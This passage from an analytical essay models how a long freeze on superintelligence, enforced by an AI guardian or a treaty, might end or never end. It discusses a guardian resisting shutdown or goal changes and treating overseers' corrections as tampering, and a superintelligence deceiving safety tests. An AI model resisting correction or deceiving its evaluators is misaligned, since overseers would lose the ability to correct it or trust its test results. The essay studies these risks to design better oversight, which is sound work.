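During a freeze, people could keep making faster chips and discovering better algorithms without using them to build advanced AI. This would create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and knowledge that developers could draw on as soon as the ban ended. Bostrom warns that progress could then be explosive and more dangerous than if AI had advanced steadily. People would also have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, consumer hardware would become powerful enough to run dangerous models, and no government could control them.

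Even slow growth in computing power adds up over a long freeze. At 5 per cent a year, the world would have about 17,000 times as much after 200 years. A project that once needed the largest data centre in the world might then fit in a modest office. A guardian could prevent some of this by restricting chips, but that would harm everyone else who uses them. Knowledge is harder to hold back, because mathematicians and neuroscientists may unintentionally discover things that help AI designers.

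An overhang can also make the end of a freeze safer. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original development path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Gan simulates a laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original path while still putting all its spare computing power into safety. Its chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Both figures depend on guesses by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

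The benefit depends on someone being able to control how laboratories use their computing power when the ban ends. A guardian that hands over on schedule could set limits itself or leave a successor to enforce them. If the guardian failed without warning, rival laboratories would have the same chips and a strong reason to use all of them for faster progress. A long freeze therefore makes a sudden failure both more likely and more harmful.

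### Growing out of danger

Some economists and philosophers argue that standing still is itself dangerous. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without ropes. The climber can fall at any moment, but staying put will exhaust their strength, so the only way to reach safety is to keep climbing. If technology stalled after people had learned to engineer pandemics but before they had good defences, humanity would face that danger for as long as the stagnation lasted.

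Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn this idea into a model. In the simplest version, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The total risk that humanity accumulates is

X = ∫ δ(A)/A' dA

The terms are as follows:

- A is the level of technology.
- δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level.
- A' is the speed at which technology advances past it.
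- X is the accumulated risk, which gives humanity a chance of e^(−X) of never suffering a catastrophe.

Faster progress means people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a dangerous stretch of development lasts 100 years with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving it. At twice the speed, the stretch lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 95 per cent. If technology stops at a level with any risk at all, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Even returning to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

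This only helps if advanced technology eventually becomes safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect that it will. Richer people care more about survival than about extra consumption, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), faster growth may make each year more dangerous but leave fewer dangerous years before people are rich enough to put safety first.

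In their worked example, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology instead stood still for 200 years at today's risk and then continued along the same path, the chance would fall to about 53 per cent. With a 1,000-year freeze, it would fall to about 24 per cent.

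The fall in risk depends on the value of extra consumption declining quickly enough as people get richer, and on safety spending being able to outpace the dangers that new technology adds. In his original version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short period of stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects. But he also found that if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research productivity fell rapidly, catastrophe might be unavoidable in the long run, whether growth continued or was frozen.

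The results also change when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing them faster does not change the total risk. If developing several at once is disproportionately dangerous, faster progress increases the total, at least before people start giving up consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that complete stagnation is safest when all the risk comes from development, because people never run the remaining experiments. Launching a superintelligence is mainly a risk of this kind, so their argument against stagnation does not settle whether to freeze superintelligence research.

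A revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, treats this as an argument against pauses in general. But the result applies to technology as a whole, and the 2024 version acknowledges that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology. A guardian's ban would also be selective, at least at first.

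### Would rich societies really choose safety?

The hope that wealth will bring safety depends on governments acting on what their citizens want. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of conquest can drive a country to spend on dangerous weapons however rich it becomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a lack of coordination could keep risk from falling. It adds that if AI systems acquire fixed values before anyone recognises the danger, people may never take the necessary precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or even reverse their result, although they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

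A reader in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thinking of superintelligence, doubts that speeding up makes sense if the most dangerous period is dangerous enough. The reader would rather spend more on safety while growth continues, which would lower the peak in risk. Under the simple model, humanity has to pass the peak sooner or later, so waiting helps only if it lowers the peak. If passing it now carried a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, and safety research during a 100-year freeze could cut that to 10 per cent, the freeze would raise humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50 to about 81 per cent, even with a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

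### What a working guardian would change

Supporters of a guardian have a good reply to the growth models, in which people become safer by developing better technology or getting rich enough to pay for protection. A guardian would protect people immediately, while technology stayed where it was. If it stopped wars and caught people preparing engineered plagues, it would remove most of the man-made state risk that makes standing still dangerous.

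Suppose the annual risk is 0.1 per cent from man-made causes and 1 in 87,000 from natural ones, and the guardian prevents 95 per cent of the man-made risk. The table shows the chance of an existential catastrophe during the freeze if every failure of the guardian causes one.

| Situation | Over 200 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology stands still without a guardian | 18% | 64% |
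| Guardian that never fails | 1% | 6% |
| Guardian with a 0.01% yearly failure rate | 3% | 15% |
| Guardian with a 0.1% yearly failure rate | 19% | 65% |

A reliable guardian makes even a very long freeze fairly safe, but one with a fatal failure rate of 0.1 per cent a year is no better than having no guardian. The guardian would compare more favourably if most failures only switched it off.

The reply also suits the Nanny and the night watchman, but not Tegmark's gatekeeper, which would block only a rival superintelligence. Under the gatekeeper, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would remain as dangerous as people allowed them to be, and nobody could ever build a superintelligence to help. People would have to reduce these risks themselves, but they could still develop vaccines and other defences, so a catastrophe would not be certain.

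If survival is the goal, even a guardian that never failed should eventually lift the ban. With the residual risk in the table and a launch risk that starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is about 67 years if safety research reduces the launch risk by 10 per cent a year, and about 440 years if it reduces it by 1 per cent a year. The guardian or its overseers would need to know how far the risk had fallen without launching a superintelligence to find out.

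## How could anyone tell that humanity is ready?

Safety research might keep lowering the risk of a launch for decades, but the people overseeing a freeze would have no way to measure the current risk. They would need an exit condition, a rule that states either when the freeze ends or what evidence would end it and who decides. Writers have proposed five kinds: a date, a safety standard, some form of consent, an improvement in people's own abilities, and a series of tests. Any of them can end the freeze while a launch is still too dangerous, or prolong it after waiting has stopped helping.

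### A fixed term

The 200-year term of Goertzel's Nanny is the easiest condition to check, because it depends only on elapsed time. The designers set the term once, before they know anything about how the research will go. Goertzel calls the number "somewhat arbitrary" and says he chose it for convenience of discussion.

If researchers learned to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, he thinks people should wait out the other 180. His wording is more flexible, since he tells the Nanny to hand over control "within" 200 years, but he doesn't say who could approve an early handover. If 200 years pass without a solution, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition that somebody has devised by then. This leaves the definition of readiness to people who are not yet born. A second term also conflicts with the Nanny's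 instructions, which require it to give control to a more intelligent AI by the deadline even if nobody has made such an AI safe. The original designers would have to build in the option of a second term, because the Nanny has a strong inhibition against changing its goals.

The survival model that gave the best launch dates also gives a rough estimate of the harm from a fixed term. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Also assume that safety research is equally likely to cut the launch risk by 10 per cent or 1 per cent a year, and that nobody knows which when the freeze begins.

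| How the launch date is set | Humanity's average chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 200 years | 79% |
| Fixed at the best single date, about 100 years | 82% |
| Chosen once people see how fast safety is improving (39 or 170 years) | 86% |

The flexible date does better than Goertzel's fixed 200 years only if people actually launch. If a permanent freeze is valued at zero, an 8 per cent chance that they postpone the launch forever would cancel the whole advantage. A fixed term is a crude measure of readiness, but it sets an end date, and in the long-run calculation having an end date matters more than getting the length right.

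### A safety standard

A technical standard would end the freeze once researchers had verified that a superintelligence would do what its makers intend, or had shown that the chance of catastrophe was below a stated maximum. Technical experts would decide whether researchers had met this standard. Bostrom thinks such rules might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria could be difficult to specify precisely enough.

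It would be difficult to show that humanity had met the criteria for readiness. When engineers can repeat a trial, about 300 successes without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Nobody can repeat the launch of a superintelligence 300 times, because the first failure might kill everyone. Experts would have to reason from theory and from weaker systems. They could end the freeze too early through overconfidence, or never end it because they insisted on proof.

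The most detailed attempt to write such a standard into law comes from MIRI's governance team. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty under which governments, not an AI guardian, would enforce the ban. It would prohibit training any AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and it would prohibit research that makes AI more capable. They intend it to last "until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous", which they think could take decades. They leave the exact test open but suggest four conditions:

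- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of this kind.
- Experts have reached a consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements about unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability. Each addition is sensible, but together they could greatly lengthen the freeze. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of being met within a century, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all of the original four would be 41 per cent, and the chance of meeting all seven would be only 21 per cent. The real figures would probably be higher, because a world that met one condition would be more likely to meet the rest.

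The draft is much more specific about review. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, must hold a review conference after three years and every three years after that. Other countries may attend and recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them, and amendments take effect only if all its members agree. Scher and colleagues value this rule because it makes the ban harder to weaken under short-term pressure, but it would make the ban just as hard to end when there are good arguments for ending it.

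A technical body could also require tests of new models trained within the limits, and use the results to decide whether to change the limits. Most of the examples in the draft's commentary are reasons to tighten them, such as a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better. The Council would therefore learn a lot from the tests about whether the ban was still working, but less about whether it was still needed.

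Scher and colleagues defend the treaty's long duration because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders who had prepared for a long halt could still choose a shorter one. They also recognise that the treaty could end because it was failing, whether or not humanity had met any of the conditions for lifting it. If leaders came to believe that a secret project was about to build a superintelligence, they might weigh that danger against cancelling the agreement and building one themselves.

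### Consent

Some proposals ask whether people agree to the launch as well as whether it is safe. The more than 71,000 signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" the following:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. firm support from the public, which the statement calls "strong public buy-in"

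The scientific condition covers more than alignment, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "will be" developed safely, which also depends on the competence and honesty of whoever builds it. The statement doesn't specify any thresholds or who would decide whether the condition is met. Experts today are far from such a consensus. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

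A long freeze would also change who the experts were. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and many of them would have to find other work under the treaty. After several decades, perhaps nobody on a scientific panel would have built an advanced system. Its members might agree because they all relied on the same few theories.

Public support is easier to measure, but the result depends on the question asked. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64 per cent of people agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. This is good evidence that people want some condition met before superintelligence is built, but it doesn't show what would persuade them that it had been met.

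Häggström's requirement of informed consent from a solid majority of the world's people is somewhat clearer, because a vote could show whether it has been met. Such a vote might still end the freeze too early for people who care most about humanity's survival. In the earlier examples, the life-expectancy rule allowed a launch at a risk of about 19 per cent, while the survival rule required the risk to fall to about 1 per cent. Häggström expects ordinary people to be far more cautious than the life-expectancy rule implies. If he is right, a vote is more likely to end the freeze too late than too early.

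*A night-watchman ASI* would leave the judgment of readiness to governments. The major powers could amend the watchman's duties or retire it by consensus, though the author wants this to be difficult. The rules should avoid naming the United States and China, because they may not be important powers in 100 years. Somebody would then have to decide which countries count as major powers, possibly during a dispute about whether to retire the watchman.

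A consensus of governments would show that each expects to gain from the change, which may have little to do with safety. A commenter on the post points out that the terms of a negotiated exit depend on what happens if the talks fail. Today the last resort is war, which the watchman would have abolished. A country that did well under the watchman could therefore refuse every offer and lose little. The powers might also agree too soon, if each believed it would win the race that followed.

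### More capable people

Yudkowsky and Soares do not want their proposed ban to last forever. Their preferred way out is to make some people much more intelligent, for example through genetic engineering, and have them solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that the problem does not look fundamentally unsolvable. But they think people today are nowhere near solving it, and that believing one has a solution is only weakly related to having one.

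A safety standard requires experts who can recognise a correct answer. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that today's experts can't reliably do this, a consensus among them would be weak evidence that humanity is ready. More capable people might be better at finding a solution and at noticing when a proposed one is wrong. The decision to end the halt would then depend on the ability of the judges as well as on the evidence.

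Another supplement, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, presents enhancement as one of the most hopeful strategies, though not easy or guaranteed. Even if enhanced researchers failed at alignment, they might design better treaties and institutions, or speed up medicine.

The blogger tsvibt (2025) supports the idea with a "reversal test" in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification). Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce existential risk. Someone who thinks that making it more intelligent wouldn't help either must believe that the present level is about the best one, which would be quite a coincidence. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence makes no difference, but it is less convincing against worries about how the change would happen. If a few thousand people became far more capable than everyone else, some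 of them might use their abilities to build weapons or take power, and the rest of humanity would have trouble checking their advice.

Enhancement is also slow. In the forum discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter describes genetic engineering of future children as a hope "on the scale of decades", and even if it succeeded completely, the children would have to grow up before doing any research. At 25 years per generation, Goertzel's term is long enough for eight generations, while a five-year pause is too short for even one.

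A guardian might forbid human enhancement altogether. Enhancement would shrink the lead that Goertzel's Nanny has over people, so the Nanny's ban on technologies that threaten its work could cover it. A guardian that banned risky biology along with AI would also rule it out. Anyone who relies on enhancement to end a freeze would have to exempt it from the ban at the start.

Nobody has proposed a precise level of ability that would count as ready. High scores on difficult problems would show intelligence, but intelligent people can still be reckless. Overseers could check how well the enhanced researchers judged their own mistakes in other fields, where the right answer eventually becomes known. This evidence would be useful, but it would take years to collect and might not carry over to superintelligence.

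### Letting tests decide

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom also models a launch that depends on evidence instead of a date chosen in advance. The model begins when AGI exists but nobody has fully deployed it. Its initial risk of causing a catastrophe is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and the decision-maker considers all seven equally likely. Safety research gradually lowers the true risk, and researchers run a new test each time it falls by another 20 per cent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

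After each pass or failure, the decision-maker updates the seven probabilities by Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each possibility by the chance of that result if the possibility were true, then rescale the products to add up to one. The next table shows the calculation for a system that passes its first three tests.

| Tests passed in a row | Average risk with no test results | Average risk given the passes | Chance that the system started at 80% risk or worse |
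|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 1 | 40% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% | 10% |
| 3 | 26% | 9% | 6% |

Three passes make a terrible system unlikely, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a fairly safe system from a moderately dangerous one. If a system is initially equally likely to have a risk of 10 or 80 per cent, two passes make the lower figure about 20 times as likely as the higher one. If the choice is between 10 and 20 per cent, it takes 20 passes in a row to make the lower figure even 10 times as likely, and a system with a 10 per cent risk has only about a one in eight chance of passing all 20.

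Researchers could not simply keep testing until the difference became clear. In the model, each new test depends on safety progress, and that progress slows down. At the rates in the earlier scenario, they would run three tests in the first year and a half, then about one every two years, and eventually one every 11 years.

Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from the end of the period, comparing the value of launching with the value of waiting for more evidence. The best policy is usually a short delay, with a launch within a year or two unless the system's initial risk was high. Testing sometimes allows an earlier launch than the best fixed pause and sometimes a safer one, and the expected result improves either way. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

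The policy also depends on taking past failures into account. A government might adopt a simpler rule that allowed a launch after any three passes in a row. A system whose risk stayed at 50 per cent would satisfy that rule after 14 tests on average, so officials who kept testing would eventually be able to approve a launch.

A more serious problem is that an AI might recognise the tests. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or abilities, and says that researchers have begun to find signs in present systems of the awareness this would require. Suppose the system in the table also had a 5 per cent chance of being a perfect deceiver, which would pass every test and then cause a catastrophe. Three passes would raise that chance to 11 per cent, because other dangerous systems tend to fail the tests and the deceiver never does. The average risk would then be about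 18 per cent instead of 9. More tests of the same kind would make the problem worse, so researchers would need a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of what the system was computing.

### Evidence that the ban prevents

Bostrom's tests start only when AGI exists, and under a guardian's freeze nobody may build it. The overseers will not lift the freeze until they have evidence that advanced AI is safe, but some of that evidence comes from studying advanced AI, which the freeze forbids.

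Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty. They expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, when humanity could no longer recover from a mistake. They also doubt that AI could do the alignment research, because early AGI might be unable to solve the problems quickly, while more capable AGI would be more dangerous to create. Both points support the treaty, but they also make it harder to know when to end it.

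A ban might still allow some of the research needed to tell whether humanity is ready. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using the models that existed when the ban began, and researchers could presumably keep studying them. Some findings would probably apply to stronger systems. If the ban began later, researchers would have better evidence, but the models still in use would also be more dangerous.

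Let u be the part of the launch risk that nobody can remove without studying advanced AI. If the risk starts at p0 and safety research reduces the rest of it at a rate of λ a year, the risk after t years of the freeze is

p(t) = u + (p0 − u)e^(−λt)

The second term shrinks towards zero, so the risk never falls below u. Suppose that p0 is 50 per cent, u is 10 per cent and λ is 10 per cent. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest if it launches after 38 years, when the risk is about 11 per cent. If the designers required a risk of 5 per cent or less before the freeze could end, believing this was merely a careful standard, they would accidentally make the freeze permanent.

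The proposed conditions differ in how much they depend on the missing evidence.

| Exit condition | Does it need evidence from advanced AI? | What it costs to do without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | No | The freeze ends on the same day whatever people have learned |
| Safety standard | Yes, unless theory alone can prove safety | The freeze may last forever |
| Consent | Not to hold a vote, but probably to inform one | People may accept or refuse a gamble whose odds nobody knows |
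| More capable people | Perhaps less than the others | Decades of waiting, and reliance on judgement that others can't easily check |
| Repeated tests | Yes | The tests cannot begin |

Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach would break the circle only if people could keep control of a finished AGI while they studied it. The draft treaty's globally monitored project might break the circle more gradually if it built stronger systems in stages and stopped when a test went badly. But the project is one of the conditions for lifting the ban, so someone would have to approve the project before it had produced any evidence.

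### When experts agree and the public does not

A designer could combine several conditions so that each made up for a weakness in another. Suppose that a freeze has the following rules:

- **Minimum term:** The ban lasts at least 30 years.
- **Technical test:** After that, it can end only while two-thirds of an independent scientific panel put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent or less.
- **Consent:** Once the panel agrees, the world's adults vote. The ban ends if more than half of all adults vote to end it.
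- **Expiry:** In year 50 and every 25 years after that, the ban lapses unless more than half of all adults vote to renew it. It can lapse only if the technical test is still met.

In year 40, the panel agrees that the risk has fallen to 1 per cent. In the vote that follows, 35 per cent of adults choose to end the ban, 45 per cent choose to keep it and 20 per cent do not vote, so the ban stays. Ten years later it comes up for renewal, and nobody has changed their mind. The ban lapses because the 45 per cent who want to keep it are less than half of all adults. Developers may then build a superintelligence that more people oppose than support.

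The same opinions produce opposite results because non-voters count against whichever side needs a majority. A fairer rule would renew the ban if more people voted to keep it than to end it. In this example, the ban would continue until at least year 75, unless another consent vote ended it first.

How much harm the delay does depends on what people care about. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety research keeps reducing the launch risk by 10 per cent a year. Humanity's chance of survival is then 99 per cent if the launch goes ahead in year 40, 98.6 per cent in year 50 and 96.5 per cent in year 75. Delaying the launch from year 40 to year 50 therefore makes little difference to survival.

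A ten-year wait matters much more to people who are already old or ill. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during that time. A 1 per cent risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, so anyone who counted only deaths among people already alive would think the public was wrong to refuse that risk. If the guardian's medicine had already cut everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, only about 56 million would die during the wait, and the refusal would look reasonable even by that count.

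The panel can estimate the risk, but its expertise does not settle whether the risk is worth taking. Some people might vote against a launch because they distrust the panel, and publishing the test results or bringing in outside reviewers might change their minds. Others might accept the 1 per cent figure but fear losing their work, or fear whoever would control the new system. More safety research would not address those fears. The overseers would have to ask voters for their reasons in order to know what to fix before the next vote.

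## Why might a temporary freeze never end?

Even after the exit condition for a freeze is met, somebody still has to lift the ban, and whoever has the power to do so may prefer to wait. In his 2026 list of ways a pause could go wrong, Bostrom warns that a moratorium that people accepted as brief could become "a de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent.

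In a footnote, he suggests that one cause could be hyperbolic discounting, the habit of caring far more about what happens now than about anything later. He compares it to deciding to swim and then balking at the edge of the cold water. On the launch date, officials think "not today", and they think the same on every new date they set.

Suppose the danger and fear of launching count as a harm of 10 on the day, the later benefits are worth 15, and officials give half weight to anything that is not immediate. Launching today is worth 15/2 − 10, or −2.5. Planning to launch next year is worth (15 − 10)/2, or +2.5. The officials sincerely plan to go ahead next year, but when next year comes the calculation is the same, so they postpone again.

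Delay can also continue without anyone being inconsistent. The people who control a launch are unlikely to be very old or very ill, so it may suit them to wait a few decades. By then a new group will have replaced them, with its own reasons for delay.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, because some rival would eventually go ahead. He is more worried about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. That worry applies well to a guardian, whose purpose is to stop rivals. The best precaution is a binding commitment made while the launch is still distant. In the example, officials would happily sign one a year ahead. Giving old and ill people seats on the deciding body would also help.

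### A guardian that judges its own work

Anyone who could rewrite a guardian's goals could take over the world, so its designers have good reason to make it resist changes. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a watchman that would prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance.

A temporary freeze becomes dangerous if the guardian enforcing it also decides whether its job is done. Suppose the guardian misreads the condition for ending the freeze, wrongly concludes that humanity is not ready, and treats its overseers' attempts to correct it as tampering. Because they cannot overpower it, the freeze continues.

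In Goertzel's proposal, the Nanny's duty to hand over control could also conflict with its duty to block threats to its work. A half-built successor could easily count as such a threat, so the Nanny might keep shutting down the project meant to replace it.

The remedy is to let someone other than the enforcing system judge when its job is done. The night-watchman post suggests dividing the watchman into separate systems, one to decide on actions, one to check that they fall within its remit and one to carry them out. A human panel could similarly decide whether the exit condition has been met, and the enforcing system would only have to obey. The post also suggests that the watchman might settle unclear rules by simulating what a panel would agree on, but then the AI would be making the judgement again.

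### Five powers with a veto

Suppose that ending the freeze requires the consent of five major powers, which review it every ten years. Each votes to end it with probability 0.7, independently of the others and of its own earlier votes. The probability that all five agree at any given review is then 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. Agreement takes about six reviews on average (1/0.17), or about 60 years. There is a 16 per cent chance that the freeze is still in force after a century.

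The number of vetoes makes a large difference, as the next table shows for powers that each agree 70 per cent of the time.

| Who has to agree | Chance at each review | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two powers | 49% | 20 years |
| All five | 17% | 60 years |
| All ten | 3% | 350 years |
| Any four of five | 53% | 19 years |
| Any three of five | 84% | 12 years |

These estimated waits are too short if disagreements last. The calculation assumes that every power decides afresh at each review, but a government whose interests have not changed will probably vote as it did before. Suppose four powers each agree 85 per cent of the time and the fifth only 10 per cent. The average is still 70 per cent, but all five agree at only about 5 per cent of reviews, and the average wait rises to about 190 years.

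The problem is worse if a power might never agree. Suppose each of the five powers has a 5 per cent chance of being a permanent opponent, and the others agree 74 per cent of the time. The overall rate of agreement is still 70 per cent, and the chance that all five agree at the first review is still 17 per cent. But there is now a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^5) that at least one power will always refuse and the freeze will never end. That is higher than the 16 per cent break-even chance in the earlier long-run example.

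Each failed review is then evidence that the freeze will be permanent. After ten failures in a row, the chance that some power will always refuse to lift it rises from 23 to 77 per cent. Holding reviews every three years, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would shorten the average wait from 60 years to 18 if each vote were independent, but it would not help if one power always refused.

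Designers could reduce disagreement by having the powers run safety tests together. If all five always reached the same verdict, they would agree to end the freeze 70 per cent of the time and wait 14 years on average. Dropping the requirement for unanimity would help more, as the table shows, but a power that expected to lose votes might refuse to accept the guardian.

### What happens if the talks fail?

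A veto also gives each power something to bargain with. The commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* pointed out that the terms for ending the freeze depend on what each power gets without a deal, which may be a continued freeze once war is ruled out.

Suppose lifting the freeze would create benefits worth 100 for two powers to divide. If failure to agree meant war, the stronger power might expect 30 and the weaker one 10, so a deal would make them better off by 60 in total. Under a peaceful freeze, they might already have 60 and 30. A deal would then add only 10, and the stronger power would refuse unless it expected more than 60. A small doubt about the benefits would be enough to stop the deal.

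The weaker power could promise a larger share, but nobody could enforce the promise if the guardian retires. One solution is to end the research freeze first and keep the guardian in place to enforce the agreement.

The commenter considers setting the fallback in advance. On Earth, it could be existing property rights plus a ban on war. A fallback for resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space, is much harder to define, and a power might reject any version that left it worse off than it expected to be without a watchman. So governments might have to start by settling some of the hard questions that the proposal was meant to postpone.

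### Why officials may prefer to wait

Officials risk far more blame for lifting a freeze than for prolonging it, because a disastrous release is much easier to see than a missing cure. Drug regulators face a similar choice. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, a strict regulator may deprive patients of helpful treatments, while a lax one may let unsafe or ineffective drugs onto the market.

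The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows how much harm delay can do without outright refusal. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, note that from the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs, not that it rejected them. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, which charged manufacturers fees and set target times for reviews. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

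Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimate that faster access to drugs under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at about 56,000 years at most. To reach that upper limit, they counted every safety withdrawal after the Acts took effect as a result of the Acts, and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. The gain was therefore at least two and a half times the loss, which suggests that the FDA had been reviewing drugs too slowly.

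It doesn't prove that fear of blame was the reason. The Acts brought in money as well as targets, so the FDA may have had too few reviewers before then. But if fear of blame does slow regulators down, it would probably affect the overseers of a freeze more. The FDA was delaying drugs that already existed, so patients could name them and campaign for them, whereas nobody would know which cures a freeze was holding back.

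One precaution is to make the overseers publish an estimate of how many deaths each further year of the freeze would cause. Another is to give them a legal duty to decide by a set date. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that people harmed by a US agency's delay can sue to compel an action the law requires, but courts will dismiss the case if Congress left the decision to the agency's discretion. By the same logic, a rule that overseers "may" lift a freeze when they are satisfied would give nobody grounds to challenge them for never deciding.

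### Who would still argue for release?

A long freeze creates jobs and fortunes that depend on it. If it ended, inspectors would lose their jobs, companies might lose their markets to a superintelligence, and leading governments might lose their position. Each has a strong reason to lobby for renewal, while the benefits of release would be spread across billions of people who may never organise. Comfortable people, who have the least reason to hurry, are also more likely to hold power. Designers could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing inspectors' pay and pensions even if the freeze ends, and by funding an independent office to argue for release at every review.

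How a freeze begins may affect who is willing to speak against it later. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if it comes from practical, technical policymaking than if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. After such a movement, people who argue for lifting the moratorium could lose their careers.

The freeze could also drive away the researchers who might show that the work can safely resume. When laboratories close, experienced people leave and students choose other fields, so safety research slows. Reviewers see little progress and renew the freeze, which discourages the next generation of researchers.

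Suppose that safety research at first reduces the launch risk at a rate of λ a year, but that the number of researchers, and the rate of progress with it, shrinks by a fraction a each year. If the risk starts at p0, then after t years it is

p(t) = p0·e^(−(λ/a)(1 − e^(−at)))

If the number of researchers falls at a yearly rate a, the risk never drops below p0·e^(−λ/a), however long people wait. With p0 at 50 per cent, λ at 10 per cent and a at 5 per cent, that minimum is about 7 per cent, so nobody could ever meet an exit condition that required a risk of 5 per cent or less. With a constant number of researchers, the risk would fall to 5 per cent in 23 years, and if the number fell by only 2 per cent a year, it would take 31. Paying for permanent research posts and training successors from the start could therefore determine whether the freeze ever ends.

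### Continue by default, or expire by default?

A temporary freeze can last indefinitely if it stays in force until somebody lifts it. If nobody makes that decision, perhaps because the powers are deadlocked or the reviewing body has stopped meeting, the guardian would go on enforcing the ban. A freeze that expires unless somebody renews it would avoid this, but the guardian would then stop enforcing the ban even if nobody had judged the research safe.

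The next table compares the rules for five powers voting independently. In the middle column, the research still looks dangerous, and each power is 90 per cent likely to want to keep the freeze. In the last column, the research looks much safer, and each power is 70 per cent likely to want to lift it.

| Rule | Chance that the freeze ends when most want to keep it | Chance that it ends when most want to lift it |
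|---|---|---|
| Continues unless all five vote to lift it | 0.001% | 17% |
| Continues unless four vote to lift it | 0.05% | 53% |
| Simple majority, with either default | 0.9% | 84% |
| Expires unless four vote to renew it | 8% | 97% |
| Expires unless all five vote to renew it | 41% | 99.8% |

Requiring unanimity makes a freeze very hard to end if it continues by default and very hard to keep if it expires by default. In the last row, a freeze that each power is 90 per cent likely to support has a 79 per cent chance of lapsing within three reviews. With a simple majority, the default makes no difference if everybody votes.

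A designer could also lower the threshold over time. Lifting the freeze might require four votes out of five for the first few decades, when a mistaken release would be most dangerous, and only three after that.

### How a freeze could end too soon

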